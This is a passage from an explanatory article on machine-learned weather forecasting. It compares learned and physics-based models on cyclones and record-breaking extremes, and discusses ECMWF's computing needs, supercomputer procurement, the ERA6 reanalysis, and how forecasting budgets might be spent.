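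Two seasons are a small sample, because the world typically has fewer than a hundred named storms a year. HWRF is also a dated baseline for intensity, since NOAA introduced a successor, HAFS, in 2023. But the US National Hurricane Center used the forecasts during the 2025 season when it predicted that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly and strike Jamaica.

The result goes against the usual case for more computing, at least at forecast time. WeatherNext Cyclones uses a 28 km grid, and a smaller version on a 111 km grid also does well, according to Google DeepMind. Forecasters had thought that good intensity forecasts needed a very fine grid, and results from physics-based forecasting support that view. When ECMWF halved its ensemble's grid spacing, its errors in cyclone pressure fell by about 20 per cent.

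A likely reason is that the network was trained on expert records of nearly 5,000 historical storms as well as gridded weather data. It can therefore learn what peak wind usually goes with the broad pattern around a storm, even if the grid is too coarse to show that peak. Google DeepMind still calls the accuracy at this resolution an open research question. The company has also raised the number of scenarios per storm from 50 to 1,000, to catch rare cases such as rapid intensification.

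### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A less favourable result for learned models had appeared in April. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, another learned model that makes a single forecast. They defined the record for each land grid cell outside Antarctica, in each calendar month, as the most extreme value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They collected the cases in 2020 that broke these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. Each case is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can account for thousands of cases.

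Over all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models had smaller wind errors. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The same happened in 2018. The learned models also predicted too few records. In their two-day forecasts, the shortfall grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken.

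Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks' forecasts have a soft ceiling near the most extreme values in their training data, whereas the equations in HRES hold in any weather. Zhongwei Zhang, who led the work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), says in KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) that high-risk applications should not rely solely on AI.

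### Do the networks fail to extrapolate?

The same straight line can appear even if a network extrapolates perfectly. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that a forecast of the average outcome is guaranteed to underpredict cases chosen for how extreme they turned out.

The formula for blurring from the discussion of Aardvark, where s is the size of the forecast's swings and ρ its correlation with the weather, can be extended to show this. If both follow normal distributions, the average forecast in cases where the weather was y standard deviations from normal is sρy, so the shortfall is

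(1 − sρ)·y

The shortfall grows in proportion to y. It is (1 − ρ²)y for the forecast with the lowest squared error, where s = ρ, and (1 − ρ)y for a forecast with realistic swings, where s = 1.

| Weather reached | Shortfall of blurred forecast, ρ = 0.95 | Shortfall of realistic forecast, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 4 standard deviations | 0.39 | 0.20 |

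The two forecasts contain the same information, but the blurred one falls short by almost twice as much, and the calculation includes no ceiling.

Selection explains the straight line better than it explains why HRES did so well. A single physics-based run usually correlates less with the weather than a good average does. If HRES were a random draw from the possible outcomes, its correlation would be ρ² and its average shortfall would equal the blurred forecast's.

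Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the ERA5-trained models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. But they had selected the records because ERA5 was extreme at those points, where ECMWF's analysis tended to be slightly milder, and this gave HRES an easier target. They saw this problem, so they also compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on records in ECMWF's analysis. HRES was again more accurate, even though GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned the operational version on analyses that included the test year.

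Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 test on a 1.5° grid, scoring every model against the same reference. Two days ahead, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when the reference was ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when it was ECMWF's analysis. For wind records, HRES had the smallest errors with either reference. The original study's temperature result therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference. The learned models' weakness in strong winds looks real, though it could come from blurring rather than a failure to extrapolate.

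A local record is also an imperfect test of extrapolation. A temperature never recorded in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a global model is trained on data from both. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because its training data included similar weather elsewhere.

### Newer models on the same kind of test

Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble because they train on the same reanalysis. Two papers tested this in October 2026. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared ECMWF's ensemble with WeatherNext 2, which is based on FGN, and an operational GenCast on heat over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event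 and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). They also counted the records hotter than every member of the ensemble.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead | Records above every member, ECMWF analysis | Records above every member, weather stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | – | 39–45% | 62–63% |
| ECMWF, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% | – |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% | 50–52% |
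| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 50–52% |

The learned ensembles did better in every region that Wessel and colleagues examined. A simple correction, fitted to two years of old forecasts, brought ECMWF's missed records down to the level of the learned models (second row). Much of the raw ensemble's problem was therefore bias and too little spread. At weather stations, all the ensembles missed at least half of the records. The station results matter most for judging which system is better, because ERA5 and ECMWF's analysis agree on few records. In 2022, ERA5 had 622,799 records and ECMWF's analysis had 795,818, with 317,268 in common.

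The comparison covers one variable in one year, before ECMWF refined its ensemble's grid from 18 to 9 km.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind, using a version of CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the old record. When scored against ERA5, all four beat ECMWF's ensemble on temperature two days ahead, by 18 to 34 per cent for heat and 34 to 41 per cent for cold. By day ten, the gains for heat shrank to 2 to 10 per cent. For wind at two days, three were 16 to 19 per cent better than ECMWF's ensemble, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29 per cent worse.

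These scores also reward a model for giving little probability to records that do not occur. About 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's two-day gain for heat came from such cases. When a heat record did occur, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 3 per cent worse than that of ECMWF's ensemble. The other three models improved whether or not a record occurred. Evidence on the most extreme events is limited because heat passed the old record by two or more local standard deviations in only 28 cases.

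### Would more compute cure the failure?

ArchesWeatherGen, which has the lowest ceiling on training compute in the first table, had the largest two-day gains for both heat and cold records. WeatherNext 2 comes from a family whose four networks each took hundreds of processor-days to train. The test favours ArchesWeatherGen, which was trained on ERA5 and started its forecasts from it, while WeatherNext 2 was fine-tuned on ECMWF's analyses. When heat records were scored against those analyses, ArchesWeatherGen kept its advantage over ECMWF's ensemble only on records broken by a wide margin. Still, a model evidently doesn't need an enormous training run to score well on records.

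For a network trained on squared error, extra compute would help slowly. The shortfall (1 − ρ²)y is the network's lowest possible squared error multiplied by y, so it shrinks only as fast as that error does. Under the six-hour scaling law that Subramanian and colleagues fitted, halving the squared error takes about 24 times the compute. Longer lead times would require more, and the law stops holding once the archive has no new data to train on. Changing what the network learns to predict can take far less compute. U-Cast's developers turned a single-forecast network into an ensemble model with 1.2 processor-days of further training.

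If some networks do fail beyond their training range, enlarging them would not add examples of unprecedented weather to the same four decades of training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes, and they cite an experiment in which the learned model FourCastNet predicted tropical cyclones much better when its training data included them. This approach would use computing, but much of it would go into running physics-based models to produce the examples.

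None of these studies varied compute within a single model design and scored the resulting forecasts on record-breaking weather. Subramanian and colleagues have networks of 15 sizes that could be tested this way. In their one trial on an extreme event, Typhoon Hagibis, the networks with more training compute did better.

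## What forecasting centres still need large computers for

ECMWF divides the computing for its daily forecasts about evenly between making the analysis and running the physics-based model forward from it. That split comes from ECMWF's *ITT380 Benchmarking* (2025), a briefing for companies that might bid to build its next supercomputer. If a learned model took over the whole forecast half at a thousandth of the computing, the total would fall from 1 to

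0.5 + 0.5/1,000 = 0.5005

so the centre would still need half of what it uses now. And daily forecasts are only part of what its computers do.

### Which jobs have become cheaper

| Job | Effect of learned models so far |
|---|---|
| Daily global forecasts | Far less computing per forecast, on a coarser grid |
| Data assimilation | No saving in ECMWF's daily operation; learned replacements are experimental |
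| Reanalysis | No saving; ERA6 takes more computing than ERA5 |
| Training | A new cost |
| Fine-grid physics runs | Little saving yet, and new demand for their output |
| Archiving and delivery | No saving; cheap forecasts can add data |

According to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its machine-learned model, AIFS, uses up to 1,000 times less energy for daily forecasts than the physics-based model, and its errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) equates the gain in accuracy with 12 to 24 hours of lead time, scored against the same physics-based analysis that AIFS starts from. Producing that analysis still takes a lot of computing.

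ECMWF also keeps its physics-based ensemble, which has a 9 km grid, compared with 31 km for AIFS. The centre calls the ensemble indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth system. 4D-Var also needs a short physics-based forecast as its first guess, so ECMWF would have to keep running the physics-based model even if nobody used its ten-day forecasts.

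Forecasting centres still need large computers to produce the fine-grid, physics-based climate runs that learned models train on. Destination Earth, a European Union programme, simulates the climate on grids of 5 to 10 km. In a tender document, ECMWF (2024) asked for a learned emulator that would train on these runs and reproduce parts of them with a small fraction of the computing. ECMWF can store only a small fraction of the runs' output, so an emulator would partly replace storage with computing.

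Storing data is a large job. According to the annual report, ECMWF held 1.4 exabytes (1.4 million terabytes) in 2025 and added 600 terabytes a day, or about 219 petabytes a year. By comparison, users received 19.8 petabytes of real-time forecasts and downloaded another 9.6 from its open-data portal. Learned models could easily increase the amount to be stored. The 7,424-member ensemble that Mahesh and colleagues ran for one summer would have filled 25 petabytes if they had kept everything.

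Deadlines also increase the size of the machine a centre needs. Modigliani, Palkovič and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services* that ECMWF needs spare capacity for faults and urgent reruns, and uses it for research the rest of the time. A quarter of the resources goes to its member and co-operating states. The cloud service lets outside users run their programs next to the archive instead of downloading large parts of it.

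### The machines that centres are buying

ECMWF's current supercomputer uses CPUs almost exclusively. *Atos to provide ECMWF with supercomputer* (Muir, 2020) reported the original contract as €80 million over four years. The current agreement ends in October 2027, and the centre opened bidding for a replacement in October 2025. ECMWF's *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility* (2025) gives 18 February 2026 as the deadline for bids and 17 December 2026 as the planned start of the new contract.

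ECMWF's next machine has separate parts for physics and for learned models. The table is based on *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility (HPCF) Clarifications* (2025) and the benchmarking briefing. Both date from August 2025, when ECMWF could still revise its plans.

| Part of the machine | Main work | Processors | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal physics partitions | Data assimilation and physics-based forecasts | CPUs expected, though suppliers may choose | Bologna |
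| Two mixed AI partitions | Daily learned forecasts, small and medium training runs | GPUs | Bologna |
| One training partition | Large training runs | GPUs | Bologna or elsewhere |

ECMWF planned to score each bid with the formula

F = F_sim^α · F_ai^(1−α)

where F_sim is the speed of the physics nodes relative to the present machine, F_ai the speed on AIFS relative to a reference, and α a weight between 0.2 and 0.3. With α = 0.25, a supplier who doubles the AI speed multiplies the score by 2^0.75, or 1.68, while doubling the physics speed multiplies it by only 1.19. The physics part has a floor, however. It must be at least 1.5 times as fast as the present machine.

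A factor of 1.5 is small compared with past upgrades. Halving the ensemble's grid spacing would take about eight times the work, so a machine that only just met the minimum would probably leave little room for it. The AI target is far more ambitious, at 100 ensemble members on a 4 km grid. Each member would have about 50 times as many points per level as one at 31 km. ECMWF evidently intends to use much of the computing that learned models save for finer grids and more members.

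The division of work between CPUs and GPUs could still change. In *GPU-adaptation of the IFS for EuroHPC machines*, Lange, Reuter and colleagues report that ECMWF's physics-based model already runs on GPUs at speeds competitive with its highly tuned CPU version, and they expect further gains. ECMWF wants the model to run on GPUs partly so that more suppliers will compete. AIFS doesn't need double precision, the 64-bit arithmetic common in scientific computing, so the centre doesn't require it in the AI partitions.

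Training is the easiest job to move to another site, because it has no daily deadline. ECMWF's official notice, *Procurement of a High Performance Computing Facility (HPCF)*, allows the training hardware to be in Bologna, in a remote data centre or in a public cloud. European weather services already train models on shared machines such as LUMI in Finland. *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond* (Helenius, 2026) puts the contract for LUMI's AI-focused successor at €387.8 million, nearly five times the value of ECMWF's 2020 contract, though weather will be only one of the new machine's uses.

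In the United States, NOAA is moving all of its operational supercomputing to the cloud, with Google Cloud as the main provider, and plans to finish by December 2027. The move includes GFS and the physics-based ensemble, which NOAA continues to run even though AIGFS needs a tiny fraction of the computing. The hardware is Google's CPU-based H4D virtual machines (Google, 2026). The UK Met Office moved to a Microsoft-hosted supercomputer in 2025.

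NOAA expects to call up extra capacity in the hurricane season. Michael Hawkins, ECMWF's head of computing systems, argues instead in *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services* that a service with strict deadlines needs guaranteed access to its own machines. The two centres disagree about who should own the computers, but neither plans to do without them.

### What ERA6 can add

The new reanalysis, ERA6, will cover more than 75 years. ECMWF is producing it on a 14 km grid, compared with 31 km for ERA5. It also uses a much newer version of the physics-based model and adds an ocean component. By the cube rule, the finer grid alone requires about (31/14)³, or 11, times as much computation per simulated day. This is a rough estimate because 4D-Var makes its repeated passes on coarser grids.

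ERA6 will reach back to at least 1950, but ERA5 already reaches 1940, so the new dataset doesn't give models that are short of data a longer record. Most developers use data only from 1979 onward, when the modern satellite era began, although they could already use the earlier decades.

Those decades might still help, and the scaling laws fitted by Subramanian and colleagues give a rough upper estimate of how much. Their training data ran from 1979 to 2016. Starting in 1950 would raise the total from 38 years to 67, or 1.76 times as many. The best number of samples grows as C^0.431, where C is compute, so a developer could use 1.76^(1/0.431), or about 3.7, times the compute without repeating the data more often. The six-hour RMSE would then fall by about 13 per cent. This assumes that the 1950s were as well observed as the 2010s, but a reanalysis of the earlier decades has few or no satellite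 readings to correct it, so it depends more on its own model.

Counting samples also exaggerates how much weather a record contains. If neighbouring states have a correlation r, then N of them are worth about

N(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent ones for estimating an average. Take r = 0.98 for states an hour apart, an invented but plausible value. The 333,000 hourly states from 1979 to 2016 are then worth about 3,400 independent ones. Keeping only every sixth state lowers r to 0.89 and N to 55,500, and the answer is still about 3,400. A network may learn more from the hourly states than this formula allows, because it is learning how weather changes rather than what its average is. But sampling the same storms more often doesn't supply new storms.

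Better training data is the more promising gain. A grid can't resolve waves shorter than two cells, which is about 63 km for ERA5 and 28 km for ERA6. ERA6's newer physics should also bring the training data closer to the analyses that centres use to start their daily forecasts. ECMWF has already had to retune AIFS once because the two didn't match. To prepare for ERA6, ECMWF has included a training benchmark at its grid spacing in a supercomputer tender.

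The benefit will come in stages, because the first release of ERA6, due towards the end of 2027, starts in 2007. A developer who trained only on that release would have less than half the record available since 1979. Training on ERA5 first and then fine-tuning on ERA6 seems the obvious workaround until the older decades are released.

### Forecasting without an analysis

With AI-DOP (direct observation prediction), ECMWF is trying to forecast without the analysis. Every ten minutes, the centre processes newly arrived observations with the same software that prepares them for 4D-Var. One part of AI-DOP's neural network encodes the gridded observations into an internal representation, another moves that representation forward in time, and a third turns it into predicted observations, such as the temperature a station will report or the radiation a satellite will measure.

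ECMWF runs two versions every day, one on a grid of about 100 km and one of about 30 km. The inputs include aircraft reports and radio occultation data, which Aardvark lacked. Forecasts are ready within minutes of the latest observations, and ECMWF sees no basic obstacle to updating them hourly or even half-hourly. The network uses only the latest 30 hours of observations, which may be a weakness because a conventional system is estimated to retain information from past observations for about four days.

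ECMWF describes the approach as skilful in the medium range on past cases. Learned systems that make their own initial state by other methods give a better idea of the gap between such systems and the standard chain. Gupta and colleagues compiled these systems' errors, shown here for 500 hPa height in metres.

| System and test period | Initial state | 1 day ahead | 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
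| XiChen, 2023 | 10.2 | 15.3 | 50 |
| FuXi Weather, 2023–2024 | 8.2 | 10.2 | 40 |
| FourCastNet 3 started from HealDA, 2022 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 33 |
| ECMWF ensemble, 2022 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 29 |

The years and grids differ, so only large differences mean much. HealDA, the encoder that Gupta and colleagues trained, comes closest. Its remaining gap on day five equals about nine hours of lead time, based on the average rate at which its errors grew between day one and day five.

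Global centres publish each analysis some hours after its nominal time and replace it only every six hours. A direct system that started from observations a few minutes old could therefore make up much of a nine-hour gap for someone who needs a forecast now. However, it would miss the observations that arrive late, which centres wait to include.

Two experiments suggest that an explicit estimate of the atmosphere's state still helps. The system in *DAWP* (2025) uses a learned assimilation step before forecasting satellite readings. Its average errors on two channels of the microwave sounder AMSU-A were 3.66 and 5.80 for forecasts 24 to 36 hours ahead. Transformer-DOP, a comparable direct method, had larger errors (4.12 and 6.65) only 12 to 24 hours ahead. DAWP's developers trained Transformer-DOP themselves, and it is not ECMWF's system.

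The other experiment tested forecasts of cloud images from an American weather satellite. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026) compares a network that used only satellite data with one that also received winds, temperature and humidity from ERA5. The network with ERA5 data did better at every lead time, and for about six hours it beat MPAS, a physics-based model. The ERA5 data seem to have covered the forecast period as well as the start, which would have given the network information that no real-time forecaster has.

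DAWP is the better evidence of the two on whether centres can drop assimilation, and it supports keeping assimilation but changing the method. A neural network could assimilate observations with far less computing than 4D-Var. Even if AI-DOP's forecasts became as good as those from AIFS, ECMWF would still need analyses for its physics-based model and for reanalysis. AI-DOP also forecasts only what instruments measure, so anyone who wants the wind at a height and place with no instrument, for example, needs another way to estimate it.

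### What a service with little hardware can run

A national weather service no longer needs a supercomputer to run a global forecast. ASTRA can produce an ensemble on one consumer graphics card, and Aardvark would run on a desktop. In October 2025 ECMWF opened its entire real-time catalogue to everyone, under a licence that allows reuse.

Forecast-in-a-Box, a portable software package, connects these pieces. It fetches the inputs, runs a learned model and draws the maps (Remete, 2026, *ECMWF and European Partners recognised with two HPCwire awards*). A related pilot project with Malawian meteorologists runs Bris, the Norwegian weather service's regional model, over Malawi. Bris was trained on data from a very different region, and the partners want to see how well it works there before they train it on local data.

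Such a service still relies on others for most of the steps in producing a forecast. Space agencies supply the satellite observations, ECMWF's analysis provides the initial state, and larger institutions trained the network, often on shared European supercomputers. A small service that only downloads the weights can't easily fix them. When ECMWF changed its analysis in 2026, it had to retune AIFS. A service still running its old copy would have had larger errors, perhaps without noticing.

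It would need its own measurements to notice. Scores against ERA5 or ECMWF's analysis are a poor guide to accuracy in a valley where neither used local thermometer readings. Local stations also improve the next forecast, because their reports can enter the global analysis. The annual report mentions a United Nations fund, the Systematic Observations Financing Facility, that supports such observations in poorer countries, and ECMWF now processes additional observations from Africa and the Caribbean. For a service in Malawi's position, working weather stations are probably a better purchase than a bigger computer.

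### Where the next unit of money would help

Forecasting centres can spend additional money on observations, on assimilation and reanalysis, on training, or on larger ensembles. The table gives a sample price and the best available evidence for each. GPU time is priced at an assumed $3 an hour, and the training price covers one final run but not the trials or the staff.

| Use | Sample price | Evidence of benefit | Main limit |
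|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | $7.3 million for eight months of commercial sounder data | Without sounders, Aardvark's initial error in 500 hPa geopotential was 121% larger | Another sounder adds less than the first ones did |
| Assimilation and reanalysis | A large share of a machine that cost about €20 million a year | Halving the initial error would add about two days of useful forecast | No budget guarantees a halving |
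| Training | $15,000 for the largest run by Subramanian and colleagues | Ten times the compute cut six-hour RMSE by 22% | The gain stalls when the archive runs out |
| Larger ensembles | $220,000 a year for 7,424 members daily | About 1% lower RMSE from 50 to 1,000 members, and much steadier estimates of rare events | Errors that all members share |

Training on this scale is so cheap that a centre with a learned model should keep training until the archive runs out. The sounder data would cost nearly as much as 500 of the largest runs in the scaling study, and nothing in that study suggests that 500 times the compute would help without new data. Training at 4 km will cost much more, and ECMWF is buying hardware for it. Yu and colleagues, among others, expect models to grow rapidly, but their training runs were too short to show what happens after the archive runs out.

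Mahesh and colleagues argue for very large ensembles, and Google DeepMind has enlarged its own for cyclones. The argument is good for estimating a 1-in-1,000 heatwave but weak for ordinary forecasts. A centre could run the extra members only when dangerous weather looks possible.

The case for spending on observations and assimilation is that they can reduce errors that no forecast network can remove. Aardvark's developers list adding more kinds of observations among their next steps, and Gupta and colleagues stress how much initial errors affect learned forecasts. The two also depend on each other. Satellite data greatly improved forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere only once centres had assimilation methods that could use it. ECMWF's *Computing power is the backbone for sustaining world-leading weather forecasts* similarly argues that Europe's satellites deliver their full value only with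 enough computing to process their data.

ECMWF was seeking support for its next supercomputer when it published that argument. In the same article, it also called for larger ensembles and more AI without ranking them, so the article doesn't show how to divide a budget. The case for funding a reanalysis is unusually strong because every developer can train on it. ECMWF cites a 2024 study that conservatively valued ERA5 at more than €1 billion a year to society, though most of that value presumably comes from uses other than training networks.

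The value of additional observations is harder to judge. Removing every sounder from Aardvark shows the value of the whole fleet, but not how much one more sounder would add. In June 2026 NOAA bought $7.3 million of sounder data from Tomorrow.io and a year of data from Orbital Micro Systems for $2.7 million (NOAA, 2026). The contracts also provide for measuring how much the data improve NOAA's forecast models and its tropical cyclone forecasts. If NOAA publishes the results, other centres will be able to compare the price of a better initial state with the price of a larger network.
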